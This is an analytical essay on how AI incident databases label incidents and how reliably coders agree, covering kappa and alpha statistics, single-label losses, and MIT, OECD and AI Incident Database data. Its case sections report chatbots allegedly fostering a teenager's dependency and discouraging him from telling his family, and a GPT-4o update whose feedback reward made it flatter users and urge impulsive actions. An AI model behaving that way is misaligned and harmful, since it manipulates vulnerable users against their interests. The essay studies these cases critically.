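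Real rankings can also stay largely accurate despite classification errors. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, the classifier put too many incidents in a few categories, but the ranking still closely matched a human-checked one.

In *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the ranking again seems more reliable than the numbers. The paper compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to US investors. It gives each incident one risk type but allows several for a passage in a company's filing. For 50% of the incidents, the company disclosed that risk type neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

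Some of those incidents may have involved a second risk that the company did disclose, so more labels could lower the 50%, but not below 26%, because for that share of incidents the company had disclosed no AI harm of any kind. The same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 33% for system failures, and 33% to 98% for harms to society such as damage to the information ecosystem. The range for harms to society is so wide that the 98% figure is hard to rely on. But if each incident stays in its original group, companies disclosed system failures at least as well as harms to society, whatever the missing labels were.

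Forced choices can also make rankings unreliable in practice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The data merged two of the human raters' answers, "not toxic" and "hard to say", and raters who gave them were not asked whether they would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, Mistral Small matched them on every comment and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 42%. Which model ranked best therefore depended on information the form did not collect.

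### Why coders who agree can get a low score

To check whether labels are reliable, researchers usually have two people code the same incidents separately and measure how often their labels match. The raw percentage can overstate reliability. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, give the example of two coders who each put 10% of items in one category and 90% in the other at random, and would still agree on 82% of the items.

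Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the coders agree. Pe is the share on which we would expect them to agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. We calculate Pe by multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding up the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

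Suppose that two coders label the 70 incidents of year 2 and agree about which categories apply to each one. The form allows only one label, so each coder separately tosses a coin for each of the 32 mixed incidents. They agree on the other 38 and, on average, on half of the mixed ones, which makes 54 out of 70, so observed agreement (Po) is about 0.77. Each coder uses "manipulation" for about 46 incidents and "misalignment" for about 24, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is (46/70)² + (24/70)², or about 0.55. Kappa is therefore about 0.49.

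The coders here don't need more training and the definitions are clear, but many researchers would take a kappa of 0.49 as a sign of a problem with one or the other. The coders would also seem to have become worse at their job, because they would score about 0.76 on the year 1 incidents, which include fewer mixed cases.

Two coders who understand every incident the same way can still have very different kappas, depending on their habits for labeling mixed incidents. If one always chose manipulation and the other always chose misalignment, they would agree on only 38 incidents in year 2, and kappa would be about 0.18. If both always chose manipulation, kappa would be 1.

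Kirilenko and Stepchenkova describe a similar problem with a traveller's online post asking the price of a hotel in a Russian city. A coder who must pick either "accommodations" or "price" has no good way to choose. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* that Cohen's kappa requires mutually exclusive categories. They propose a version that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and pools the results. The two coin-tossing coders would score 1 on this version if the form let them tick both boxes.

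A high kappa has the opposite weakness, since coders can reach it by following a clear rule that leaves out information. Allmendinger and colleagues gave two language models six tie-breaking rules to apply in a fixed order, and the models' kappa for risk type was between 0.88 and 0.90. One rule puts an attack on an AI system under security even if it leaked personal data. Two coders who follow this rule will agree about such a leak, and neither will count it under privacy. The researchers recorded types of harm separately and allowed several per incident, but a leak goes under "human or fundamental rights", along with discrimination and surveillance, so the number of uncounted privacy cases is still unknown.

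### Wrong labels and incomplete labels

A single label can be correct and still leave the record incomplete. When a coder labels a mixed incident "manipulation", the label is correct because that category applies, but the record omits the other categories that also apply.

Guerdan and colleagues separate these two problems mathematically. In their model, each rater has a set of answers they would consistently accept if they were careful. Mistakes can change that set, and the rater must then pick one answer from it. The researchers proved that, even if raters make no mistakes, their forced choices aren't enough to determine how often they would have accepted each set, unless the form has a separate option for every possible set. With two categories, this only means adding "both", but the MIT taxonomy's seven domains would need 127 options.

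Suppose ten people code one incident, and five choose manipulation and five choose misalignment. All ten might think that both apply and be picking at random, or five might think it is purely manipulation and the other five purely misalignment. The labels are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the coders disagree about what happened.

Adding coders therefore helps much more with mistakes than with omissions. If three careful coders all follow the rule of choosing manipulation when both labels apply, their majority vote will leave out just as much misalignment as one coder would. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, forced choices sometimes did more harm than mistakes when people were choosing between AI judges, even with an error rate of 30%. Mistakes still had a large effect on estimates of how common something was.

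The standard way to correct a category's count for coding mistakes is to check a sample of labels against a carefully made answer key. Analysts use the sample to measure precision, the share of the category's labels that are right, and recall, the share of its true cases that the coders found. They then estimate the true count by multiplying the recorded count by precision and dividing by recall.

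This also corrects for omissions only if the answer key lists every category that applies to each incident. In year 2, when the coding rule puts manipulation first, coders record 8 cases of misalignment. If the key follows the same rule, it also has 8, so precision and recall are both 100% and the estimate stays at 8. If the key lists every category that applies, it has 40 cases. Recall is then 20%, and the estimate is 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. With a key that allows one label per incident, coders can therefore score perfectly even when their count is 80% too low.

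### What can be corrected

An analyst who knows which label coders choose when two apply, and how often the categories overlap, can estimate the true counts. Suppose coders always choose "manipulation" over "misalignment". Then all the hidden cases of misalignment in year 2 are among the 62 incidents labelled "manipulation". The analyst rereads a random 31 of them and finds that 16 also involve misalignment. Doubling this gives an estimated 32 hidden cases, and adding the 8 recorded ones gives 40, with a sampling error of about 8 either way. This is precise enough to show that the recorded figure is far too low, and it takes much less work than recoding every incident. Researchers in other safety fields have done similar recounts.

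The sample has to come from the period being estimated. In year 1, only a quarter of the incidents labelled "manipulation" also involved misalignment. An analyst who applied that figure to year 2 would estimate about 24 cases of misalignment instead of 40, and would miss most of the increase.

Overlap rates from another repository could be an easy way to estimate roughly how much overlap the MIT tracker's single labels leave out. *RiskNet* allows several MIT domains per incident, and two experts independently reviewed a language model's labels for 2,285 of its incidents. But *RiskNet* draws heavily on Chinese-language news, so its mix of incidents may be different. A model labelled the rest of the incidents, and on subdomains it scored only 0.58 on a scale where 1 means no missing or wrong labels, so some of the overlap in the full dataset is probably error.

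If nobody has recorded which incidents fit more than one category, the labels show only that a category's true count lies between its recorded count and the total number of incidents. When coders always choose manipulation over other labels that also fit, the true count of misalignment could be anywhere from 10 to 50 in year 1 and from 8 to 70 in year 2, so an analyst can't tell whether it rose or fell. An analyst who knows the rule can treat the recorded count as exact for the category that always takes priority, but someone has to go back to the original reports to count the others.

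A rule that changes over time is worse, because it can create a trend even when the incidents themselves haven't changed. Suppose coders labeled incidents involving both manipulation and misalignment as manipulation in year 1 and as misalignment in year 2. Recorded misalignment would rise from 10 to 40, and recorded manipulation would fall from 40 to 30 although its true count rose by 55%. If the repository has documented both rules and the date of the change, an analyst can at least avoid comparing the two years. An unwritten rule can change without anyone noticing. For example, if coders choose whichever harm the headline mentions, the recorded trend will change when journalists become interested in a different harm.

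Recoding every year under one rule removes the drift. The MIT tracker's plan to reclassify its whole database with a newer model would do this if the model applied its instructions consistently to old and new incidents. Reclassification would not recover the categories hidden by single-label coding if the new instructions still allowed only one domain per incident.

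## Do coders agree on which label wins?

Two coders who read the same reports about an AI incident often choose different labels. Even when they choose the same label, both may have left out a second category that also applies.

### The MIT pilot

In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study of the labels in its tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports on ten incidents. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's language model and couldn't use prior knowledge of the incidents. They applied five taxonomies, giving each incident ten ratings for severity of harm, three for cause, and one category each for risk level under the EU AI Act, domain and subdomain. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels.

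Severity and EU risk level both run from low to high, so the researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A 1 against a 4 therefore counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The reviewers' agreement was 0.31 on severity, which researchers conventionally call "fair", and 0.56 on EU risk level, which they call "moderate".

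The severity score is little help in judging whether coders agree on which label wins, because each type of harm has its own rating and the disagreement was about how bad each harm was. The score may also understate how much the reviewers agreed. Most incidents involve only a few of the ten harms, so most ratings are at the bottom of the scale. In the tracker's data, Giudici and colleagues found 1,166 of 1,498 incidents at level 1 for direct financial harm. When most ratings are the same, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot.

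Coders must choose between competing categories for domain, subdomain and cause. The researchers counted how often two coders made the same choice. With ten incidents, changing one label moves the agreement score for domain or subdomain by 0.10. If two coders agreed on seven of ten incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 35% to 93%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

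The ten incidents also have a different mix of domains from the tracker as a whole. The researchers took one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Human-computer interaction, the domain of Ayrin's case, therefore makes up 10% of the pilot but 3% of the tracker's June 2026 data. The malicious actors domain makes up 20% of the pilot and 38% of the tracker. If some domains are harder to tell apart than others, agreement across the whole tracker could be higher or lower than in the pilot.

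The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the reviewers disagreed because they had different experience, the reports were incomplete and the taxonomies required judgement. Having to choose one category when two fit could be another reason, but the pilot didn't test for it.

### Why matching the experts isn't enough

The pilot's main purpose was to find out whether language models could classify incidents as well as people. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time. They compared each model's labels with the reviewers' consensus and used the agreement between the two reviewers as the benchmark.

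Most models scored close to that standard on domain, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it. The models that fell short on subdomain missed the standard by about one incident. All eight scored well above it on cause. EU risk level was much harder, and four models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The models' wrong ratings had no strong direction, with 43% too high and 57% too low.

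The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the EU instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on every taxonomy. But the researchers developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates the model's performance. They plan to hold back some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

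The comparison also favours the models, because each model is scored against the consensus while the reviewers are scored against each other. Suppose the reviewers disagree on four of the ten incidents and settle two in each reviewer's favour. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight incidents, but they match each other on only six. A model that also matches the consensus on eight would seem to beat the human standard by two incidents, although it did no better than either reviewer.

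Even a perfect score wouldn't show that one label was enough. In the earlier example, where a scammer gets past a weak filter and makes a fake video of a company director, one reviewer might choose malicious actors and the other system failure before they settle on malicious actors. A model that labels the case malicious actors then gets full credit, and one that labels it system failure gets none. The score measures whether the model resolves overlaps as the reviewers did, not how often overlaps occur.

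Self-consistency has the same limitation, since a model can leave out the same category every time. The researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident overview* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, according to the tracker's main page, nobody has completed a systematic validation study. These statements are compatible, but how reassuring the first one is depends on how well the experts agree, and for severity their kappa is 0.31.

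### Agreement on 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coding 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could plausibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and the rest from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database.

Coders could give each incident one label for harm to the individual child, one for harm to the wider population and one for the primary failure mode (how the system or the people around it failed). If the reports described several failures, coders chose the most proximal, meaning the one most directly involved in the harm. The researchers mention contributing failures in their worked examples but don't count them.

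Two people independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing any disagreements. The researchers measured agreement on harms and failure modes with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (Do ÷ De)

When two coders choose between unordered categories, Do is the share of incidents on which their labels differ. De is the share on which we would expect their labels to differ if we pooled all the labels and dealt them out at random. Alpha values of 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa, but alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

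Alpha, which measures agreement between coders, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. The second score is at the bottom of the tentative range, so Jiao and colleagues treat all findings that depend on the failure-mode labels as provisional. Coders also flagged incidents where the full harm wasn't confirmed in the reports and they had to imagine a plausible worst case. Kappa for that flag was 0.58.

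Based on the final counts, two incidents drawn at random from the dataset would have different failure modes about 83% of the time. An alpha of 0.67 means the coders disagreed about a third as often as that, so they probably chose different failure modes for about 27% of the sample, or 41 incidents.

Coders had particular trouble separating violations of contextual norms from failures to comply with rules. The researchers' example of a norm violation is Snap's "My AI" chatbot, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Their example of noncompliance is Amazon keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked for them to be deleted. Together, the two categories contain 625 incidents, or 47% of the dataset, so confusion between them could change the main findings considerably.

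Clearer definitions would help with only some of this disagreement. If Snap's chatbot also broke a rule that protects children, both labels would be correct. The instruction to pick the most proximal failure should lead coders to choose whatever happened last. Yet they coded noncompliance, often a background condition, as the primary failure in 227 incidents. Perhaps the reports on those cases focused on a regulator's complaint and explained little else.

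Coders can agree much better when they know more about the cause and have fewer categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. They wrote a rulebook, tested it on about a fifth of the incidents and refined it. When they later relabelled 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). This shows that people can apply a single cause label consistently, but it doesn't show that each failure had only one cause.

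### How one death was coded

One incident Jiao and colleagues analyze is the suicide of a 14-year-old who had developed a close relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months. Their account of the case includes more information than the three fields could hold.

| Field | Label | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the child | Loss of life | The psychological harm before the death |
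| Harm to the population | Damage to public health | Any second harm to the public |
| Primary failure mode | Over-reliance or misleading anthropomorphic (humanlike) design | No crisis response to signs of self-harm; emotionally intimate conversation available to a minor |

The label for harm to the child records the most serious outcome, which is reasonable. But the death then doesn't count among the 409 incidents of psychological harm, even though that category covers self-harm and compulsive use. The researchers argue that the failure mode captures the psychological pathway, but anyone who charts psychological harm without also reading the failure mode field will miss the case.

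The failure mode also combines the child's reliance on the chatbot with the company's design. Each could lead to a different lesson, such as warning families about dependence or changing how the chatbot presents itself.

The missing crisis response is arguably the most practical detail, but it does not appear in the counts. The closest category is probably inadequate oversight. The other three failure modes in that group account for 771 of the group's 779 incidents, so inadequate oversight can have been the primary failure in at most eight. A regulator using these figures to decide whether chatbot companies need better crisis procedures could easily conclude that the problem is rare.

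The researchers were able to learn from this case because they described it in prose. They recommend mandatory escalation when a child shows signs of crisis, and safety tests that cover whole conversations instead of single replies. Anyone who wanted to draw similar lessons from the other incidents would have to go back to the summaries or original reports.

The population field may have the opposite problem, with coders adding harms on thin evidence. Being expected to give exactly one answer can encourage them to find one. They filled in the field for 1,329 of the 1,331 incidents, including 110 for which the reports didn't support any label for harm to an individual. They even coded a single death as "damage to public health".

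Jiao and colleagues also chose another label over psychological harm in their example of sexual deepfakes. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as one of representation and dignity, reasoning that it lay in how others saw the girls. That category is the largest in their study, with 475 incidents. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reported that most of their incidents combining psychological harm with malicious use involved pornographic images made without the person's knowledge. Both choices make sense, but a difference between the two studies in the amount of psychological harm would partly reflect their coding rules.

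### Which failures occur together?

Each record in the child-incident data has only one primary failure, so the data can show which harms occur with each failure but not which failures occur together. For example, 49 of the 146 incidents labelled as over-reliance or misleading design also have psychological harm as the individual harm. But the dataset would look the same whether every chatbot with a misleading design also lacked a crisis response or none did.

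Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they illustrate combinations of failures through cases and don't measure them. They find that the most serious harm categories each have several different primary failure modes, and take this as support for using several layers of protection. That variety could arise because each incident has one failure that differs from case to case, or because each has several failures and coders recorded only one. Layers of protection would be useful in both situations, but only in the second could fixing any one of the failures have prevented the same incident.

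A more specific recommendation has the same problem. Of the 447 incidents of sexualization and sexual exploitation in the dataset, the primary failure was a violation of contextual norms in 138, malicious use in 100 and noncompliance in 78. The researchers conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of these incidents. They may be right, but this doesn't follow from the counts, because someone who violates a school's norms by making sexual images of a classmate may also be using the tool maliciously. Malicious use could therefore have contributed to anywhere from 100 to all 447 incidents.

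Li and colleagues avoided this problem by letting coders record every failure mode that applied. They studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and recorded up to two harms per incident. When someone submitted false AI-generated information to a court, the coders recorded both hallucination, because the model made up the information, and improper use, because the person hadn't checked it. The researchers considered both failures necessary for the harm. Under a rule that keeps only the most proximal failure, coders would probably record just improper use, because the person acted last, and the record would then contain a lesson for lawyers but none for the developer.

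### How common are cross-category incidents?

Estimates of how many incidents have more than one label vary widely. In the Agent Incident Registry, 78% of the records within the scope of its mechanism categories have more than one mechanism. In the data from Li and colleagues, at most 12% of incidents have more than one failure mode, assuming each incident has at least one. The table shows the average number of labels per incident and how many labels would be lost if coders could keep only one.

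| Source | Incidents | Categories | Labels per incident | Labels lost if coders keep one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittaras and McGregor | 41 | Open list of technical causes | 3.78 | 74% |
| Agent Incident Registry | 451 | Ten mechanisms | 2.14 | 53% |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | 14 failure modes | 1.12 | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, grouped by stage | 499 | Four groups of failure modes | 1.08 | 8% |

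The highest figure comes from *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), which piloted the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy on about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time. Annotators had no fixed list of causes and could add new ones as they went. They first identified what a system was for, then used earlier incidents involving similar systems and their own expertise to infer how it worked and why it failed.

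This method finds many possible causes, but some may not have contributed to the incident. The annotators marked 51% of their labels as "potential" and the rest as "known". The labels include the systems' goals, which were nearly always known, so the causes were probably less certain than the average label. If every goal was known, and methods and causes were equally uncertain, about 1.5 of the average incident's 3.78 technical causes were known. But the taxonomy covers only technical causes, so adding misuse or weak oversight would raise the number of causes.

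Li and colleagues found much less overlap, partly because they used a fixed list and looked for the failures that contributed most directly. Their incidents also included 198 cases of malicious use, many of them deepfakes. News reports on a deepfake usually describe what the perpetrator did and may not mention the safeguards in the image generator. A record with one failure mode can therefore mean that only one thing went wrong, or that journalists found out about only one.

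Their estimate also depends on how detailed the categories are, even for the same incidents. With 14 failure modes, the 499 incidents have 557 labels, 58 more than if each had one. The researchers also sort these failure modes into four groups: design, development and evaluation, release, and use. Counting by group leaves 41 extra labels. For example, an incident with both a hallucination and a failed safeguard has two failure modes, but both belong to development and evaluation. Merging categories can only reduce the overlap, so a repository with very broad categories will seem to have few cross-category incidents.

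An incident can also cause several types of harm, and some taxonomies allow for this. The types of harm in AIAAIC's taxonomy are not mutually exclusive, according to *AI Harmonics* (2025), which uses AIAAIC data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, an older view of the tracker, covers incidents with at least moderate harm in several categories, such as physical injury and property damage. The number of these incidents rose every year from 2012 and almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. If the total number of incidents grew by 50% that year, in line with TIME's figures, their share of the total rose by up to a third. Malicious actors accounted for a growing proportion of these incidents over the five years before the page's analysis.

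This trend depends on the ten harm categories and the tracker's severity threshold. If the tracker combined infrastructure with property, damage to a power station might count as one type of harm instead of two. If it included minor harms, many more incidents would qualify. The trend also depends on severity ratings, for which the pilot's reviewers had a kappa of only 0.31. With ten types of harm to rate, one mistakenly high rating can make an incident with a single serious harm look like one with two.

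None of these figures measures the overlap among the tracker's seven domains. Because the domains mix harms with causes, they probably overlap more than a list of seven harms would. To measure the overlap, two coders could independently mark every domain that applies to each incident in a sample, then choose one domain per incident. If they marked the same domains but chose different ones, the disagreement would come from having to pick only one. If they marked different domains, the problem would be in the reports or the definitions.

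## Where does an incident go when manipulation is also misalignment?

An incident that involves both manipulation and misalignment is usually coded as something other than misalignment. In the AI Incident Database's MIT labels, the subdomain for misalignment, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", contains at most 8 of 988 incidents, while the one for fraud and targeted manipulation contains 193. The gap depends partly on which incidents happen and which ones journalists hear about, but it also comes from definitions that classify manipulation by who intended it.

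### Who intends the influence?

Five of the MIT subdomains mention manipulating people, but manipulation has a different role in each definition. The AI Incident Database lists these definitions side by side.

| Subdomain | How manipulation comes in | Who intends it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Someone uses AI to sway politics, opinion or behaviour | People running a campaign |
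| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Someone uses AI to gain an advantage over others | A person with a target |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | A user's trust gives others an opening | A third party, or nobody |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | A misaligned system manipulates people to reach a goal | No person; the behaviour comes from the system's goal |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | A system is able to manipulate people in ways that could cause mass harm | Anyone or nobody |

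Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely man that nobody else understands him. If a scammer wrote its instructions, the case belongs in 4.3. If a government ran thousands of these chatbots to change how people vote, it belongs in 4.1. If the model learned this in training because people gave higher ratings to replies that made them feel understood, it belongs in 7.1. If the man simply came to depend on a chatbot that echoed his own words, 5.1 fits best. The transcript could be the same in all four cases. A coder would need to see the chatbot's instructions or know how the developer trained it to tell them apart, and a news report seldom includes either.

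An incident is particularly hard to place when the company profits from users' attachment. If the company wanted users to become dependent, it arguably used AI to gain an advantage over them, as in 4.3, though the examples in that definition are things like blackmail and plagiarism. The incident could also go in 7.1, which covers systems that conflict with the goals of designers or users, because a model can do what its designer wants and still work against the person using it.

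A company's commercial motive doesn't establish its intent. New York Times reporting in the AI Incident Database describes OpenAI as under pressure to keep increasing the number of people who use and pay for ChatGPT, while the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Both descriptions could be accurate whether or not anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become attached.

Hypothetical risks are easier to code because the writer usually explains the mechanism. One entry in the MIT repository, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, is about an assistant that pursues a metric that differs from how people would judge the outcome, and so may not benefit the user as they expected. The entry is coded under 7.1, with its timing as pre-deployment. An incident report about the same problem would probably start with an unhappy user and might never include the metric.

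### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), he had reportedly started using ChatGPT in late 2024 and discussed suicidal thoughts with it from January. The transcripts reportedly contain empathetic replies, but allegedly also replies that gave him information about methods, validated his attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that its design choices nurtured dependency and its safeguards failed.

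A language model classified the incident as 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use. It coded the AI as the main cause, the harm as unintentional and the timing as after deployment. The 5.1 label is reasonable because its definition covers emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI systems. Jiao and colleagues chose a similar label for the Character.AI case.

But the record's short description would support other labels. Information about suicide methods fits 1.2 (exposure to toxic content), which includes harmful advice. Failed safeguards suggest 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). The allegation about design choices could support 7.1 if those choices included what the company rewarded in training.

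The manipulation allegation is the hardest to classify. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam" and displaced his relationships with family and friends. If a person had done this deliberately, many people would call it manipulation. But the complaint describes no scammer or propagandist, so 4.1 and 4.3 don't fit well. That leaves 7.1, which requires a claim about the system's goals, or 5.1, which records the boy's reliance on the chatbot rather than the chatbot's alleged conduct.

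The parents didn't have to choose one theory in court. Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims side by side:

- design defect, under strict liability (which doesn't require proof of carelessness)
- failure to warn, under strict liability
- negligent design
- negligent failure to warn
- a violation of California's unfair competition law
- wrongful death
- a survival action, which pursues claims that Adam himself could have brought

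A design claim is about how the product works, while a failure-to-warn claim is about what the company told people about it. The parents kept both kinds of claim in their *First Amended Complaint*. According to a Wall Street Journal article in the incident record, they also alleged in the amended suit that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before Adam's death.

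That allegation makes the label harder to choose. If the model was following looser rules, it may have done what its developer specified, and the fault would lie in the rules. Someone could still call this misalignment because the behaviour conflicted with the user's interests, but there would be less reason to think the system was pursuing its own goal.

OpenAI expressed condolences and announced plans for stronger safety measures. The record also includes a later statement about lawsuits of this kind, in which the company called the cases "tragic and complex".

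### The same death in the OECD monitor

The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* gives the case two harm types, physical (death) and psychological. It lists children as the affected group and links the case to five of the OECD's AI principles, including safety, human rights and accountability. The monitor can therefore record several harm types in practice, although its methodology doesn't explain how. This records the harm better than a single MIT domain does, but it includes no label for why ChatGPT behaved as it allegedly did.

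The machine-written explanations for individual articles leave the cause unsettled. For one article, the model attributed the harm to the "use and malfunction (or inadequacy)" of ChatGPT. For another it wrote "malfunction or misuse", and for others it referred only to the system's use and outputs. These explanations could lead to very different remedies, yet they all support the same classification as an AI incident.

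A second entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths*, combines the death of a teenager, apparently Adam Raine, with a murder-suicide in Connecticut. It has the same harm types as the first entry, but its principles include transparency instead of human rights, and its affected groups are consumers, the general public and children. Someone counting events that affected children would probably count Adam's death twice. Allowing several labels per entry doesn't help if the OECD hasn't settled which articles belong to which event.

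### What each label would suggest

Each label for the Raine case points to a different response.

| Label | Allegation or fact behind it | Response it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance | He confided in the chatbot for months | User education and warnings about dependence |
| 1.2 Toxic content | The chatbot gave information about methods | Content filters |
| 7.3 Lack of robustness | Safeguards failed | Better safeguards, tested in long conversations |
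| 7.1 Misalignment | Design choices nurtured dependency | Different training incentives |
| Children (the OECD's affected group) | He was 16 | Age checks and parental controls |

The idea of requiring age checks comes from a label for who was harmed. No MIT subdomain is specifically about children, so someone who charts only the domains would have to think of age checks independently.

The remedies the family asked for fall under more than one of these labels. California Insider's *Lawsuit Blames ChatGPT for California Teen’s Death* lists age verification, blocking requests for suicide methods, and warnings about psychological dependency. None of these would directly change how OpenAI trains its models. The family argues that the death resulted from design choices meant to maximise engagement. If they are right, a company could adopt all three remedies and leave those choices in place.

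*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of their allegations resemble claims that states had recently settled with Meta. An official who starts from that comparison may think of ChatGPT mainly as a successor to social media, which isn't a category in the MIT taxonomy.

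### How a feedback signal produced flattery

In another case, the developer explained the cause within about a week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI first explained the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

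The post-mortem describes training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

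An invented example shows how a change in weights can favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6, although the replies are the same and nobody has asked the model to flatter anyone. The flattering reply scores higher whenever user feedback counts for more than 37.5% of the reward.

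OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't give the real weights, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It also noted that the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

According to OpenAI, the updated model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It did not report how many users were harmed, if any.

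OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they rewarded similar things to the model's training. None of the tests used to decide on release specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a few users, the company looked at preferences, usage and the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had added to training. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in that trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

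This was a training failure because the rewards encouraged behaviour that OpenAI's own published guidelines for its models discourage. That fits the definition of 7.1, which includes misaligned behaviour that people introduce by accident during development. It was also a manipulation risk, because approval and emotional reinforcement can change what people believe or do whether or not the advice is good. Training caused the behaviour that created this risk, so a coder who chooses one label leaves out either the training failure or the manipulation risk.

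The timing axis has a similar problem. The fault arose before deployment and affected users afterwards. Under the MIT rule, the timing should therefore be "Other", but only 8 of the 988 incidents have that value.

OpenAI did not describe the behaviour as "manipulation" or the fault as "misalignment", though its first statement promised steps to "realign" the model. The software developer Willison (2025) called the problem "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's post-mortem to a good report on a service outage. Someone searching a database for "manipulation" or "misalignment" could easily miss the event.

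Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so it cannot explain his death. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the problem, but that isn't evidence of what caused the replies he received. His incident record includes a New York Times article about what OpenAI did when users lost touch with reality, which describes a change to ChatGPT that destabilised some people. A coder who reads all the reports together could mistake the cause of one event for the cause of another.

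### How many incidents have each label?

The AI Incident Database's MIT page lists 261 incidents in domain 7 (system safety, failures and limitations), of which 253 are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. Subdomain 7.1 has at most 8, because the remaining 8 also cover three other subdomains. That makes 7.3 at least 31 times as common as 7.1, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation at least 24 times as common as 7.1.

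The MIT tracker has much the same pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* places the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 incidents in 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). The initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* places 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors (77%) in 4.3 (fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation).

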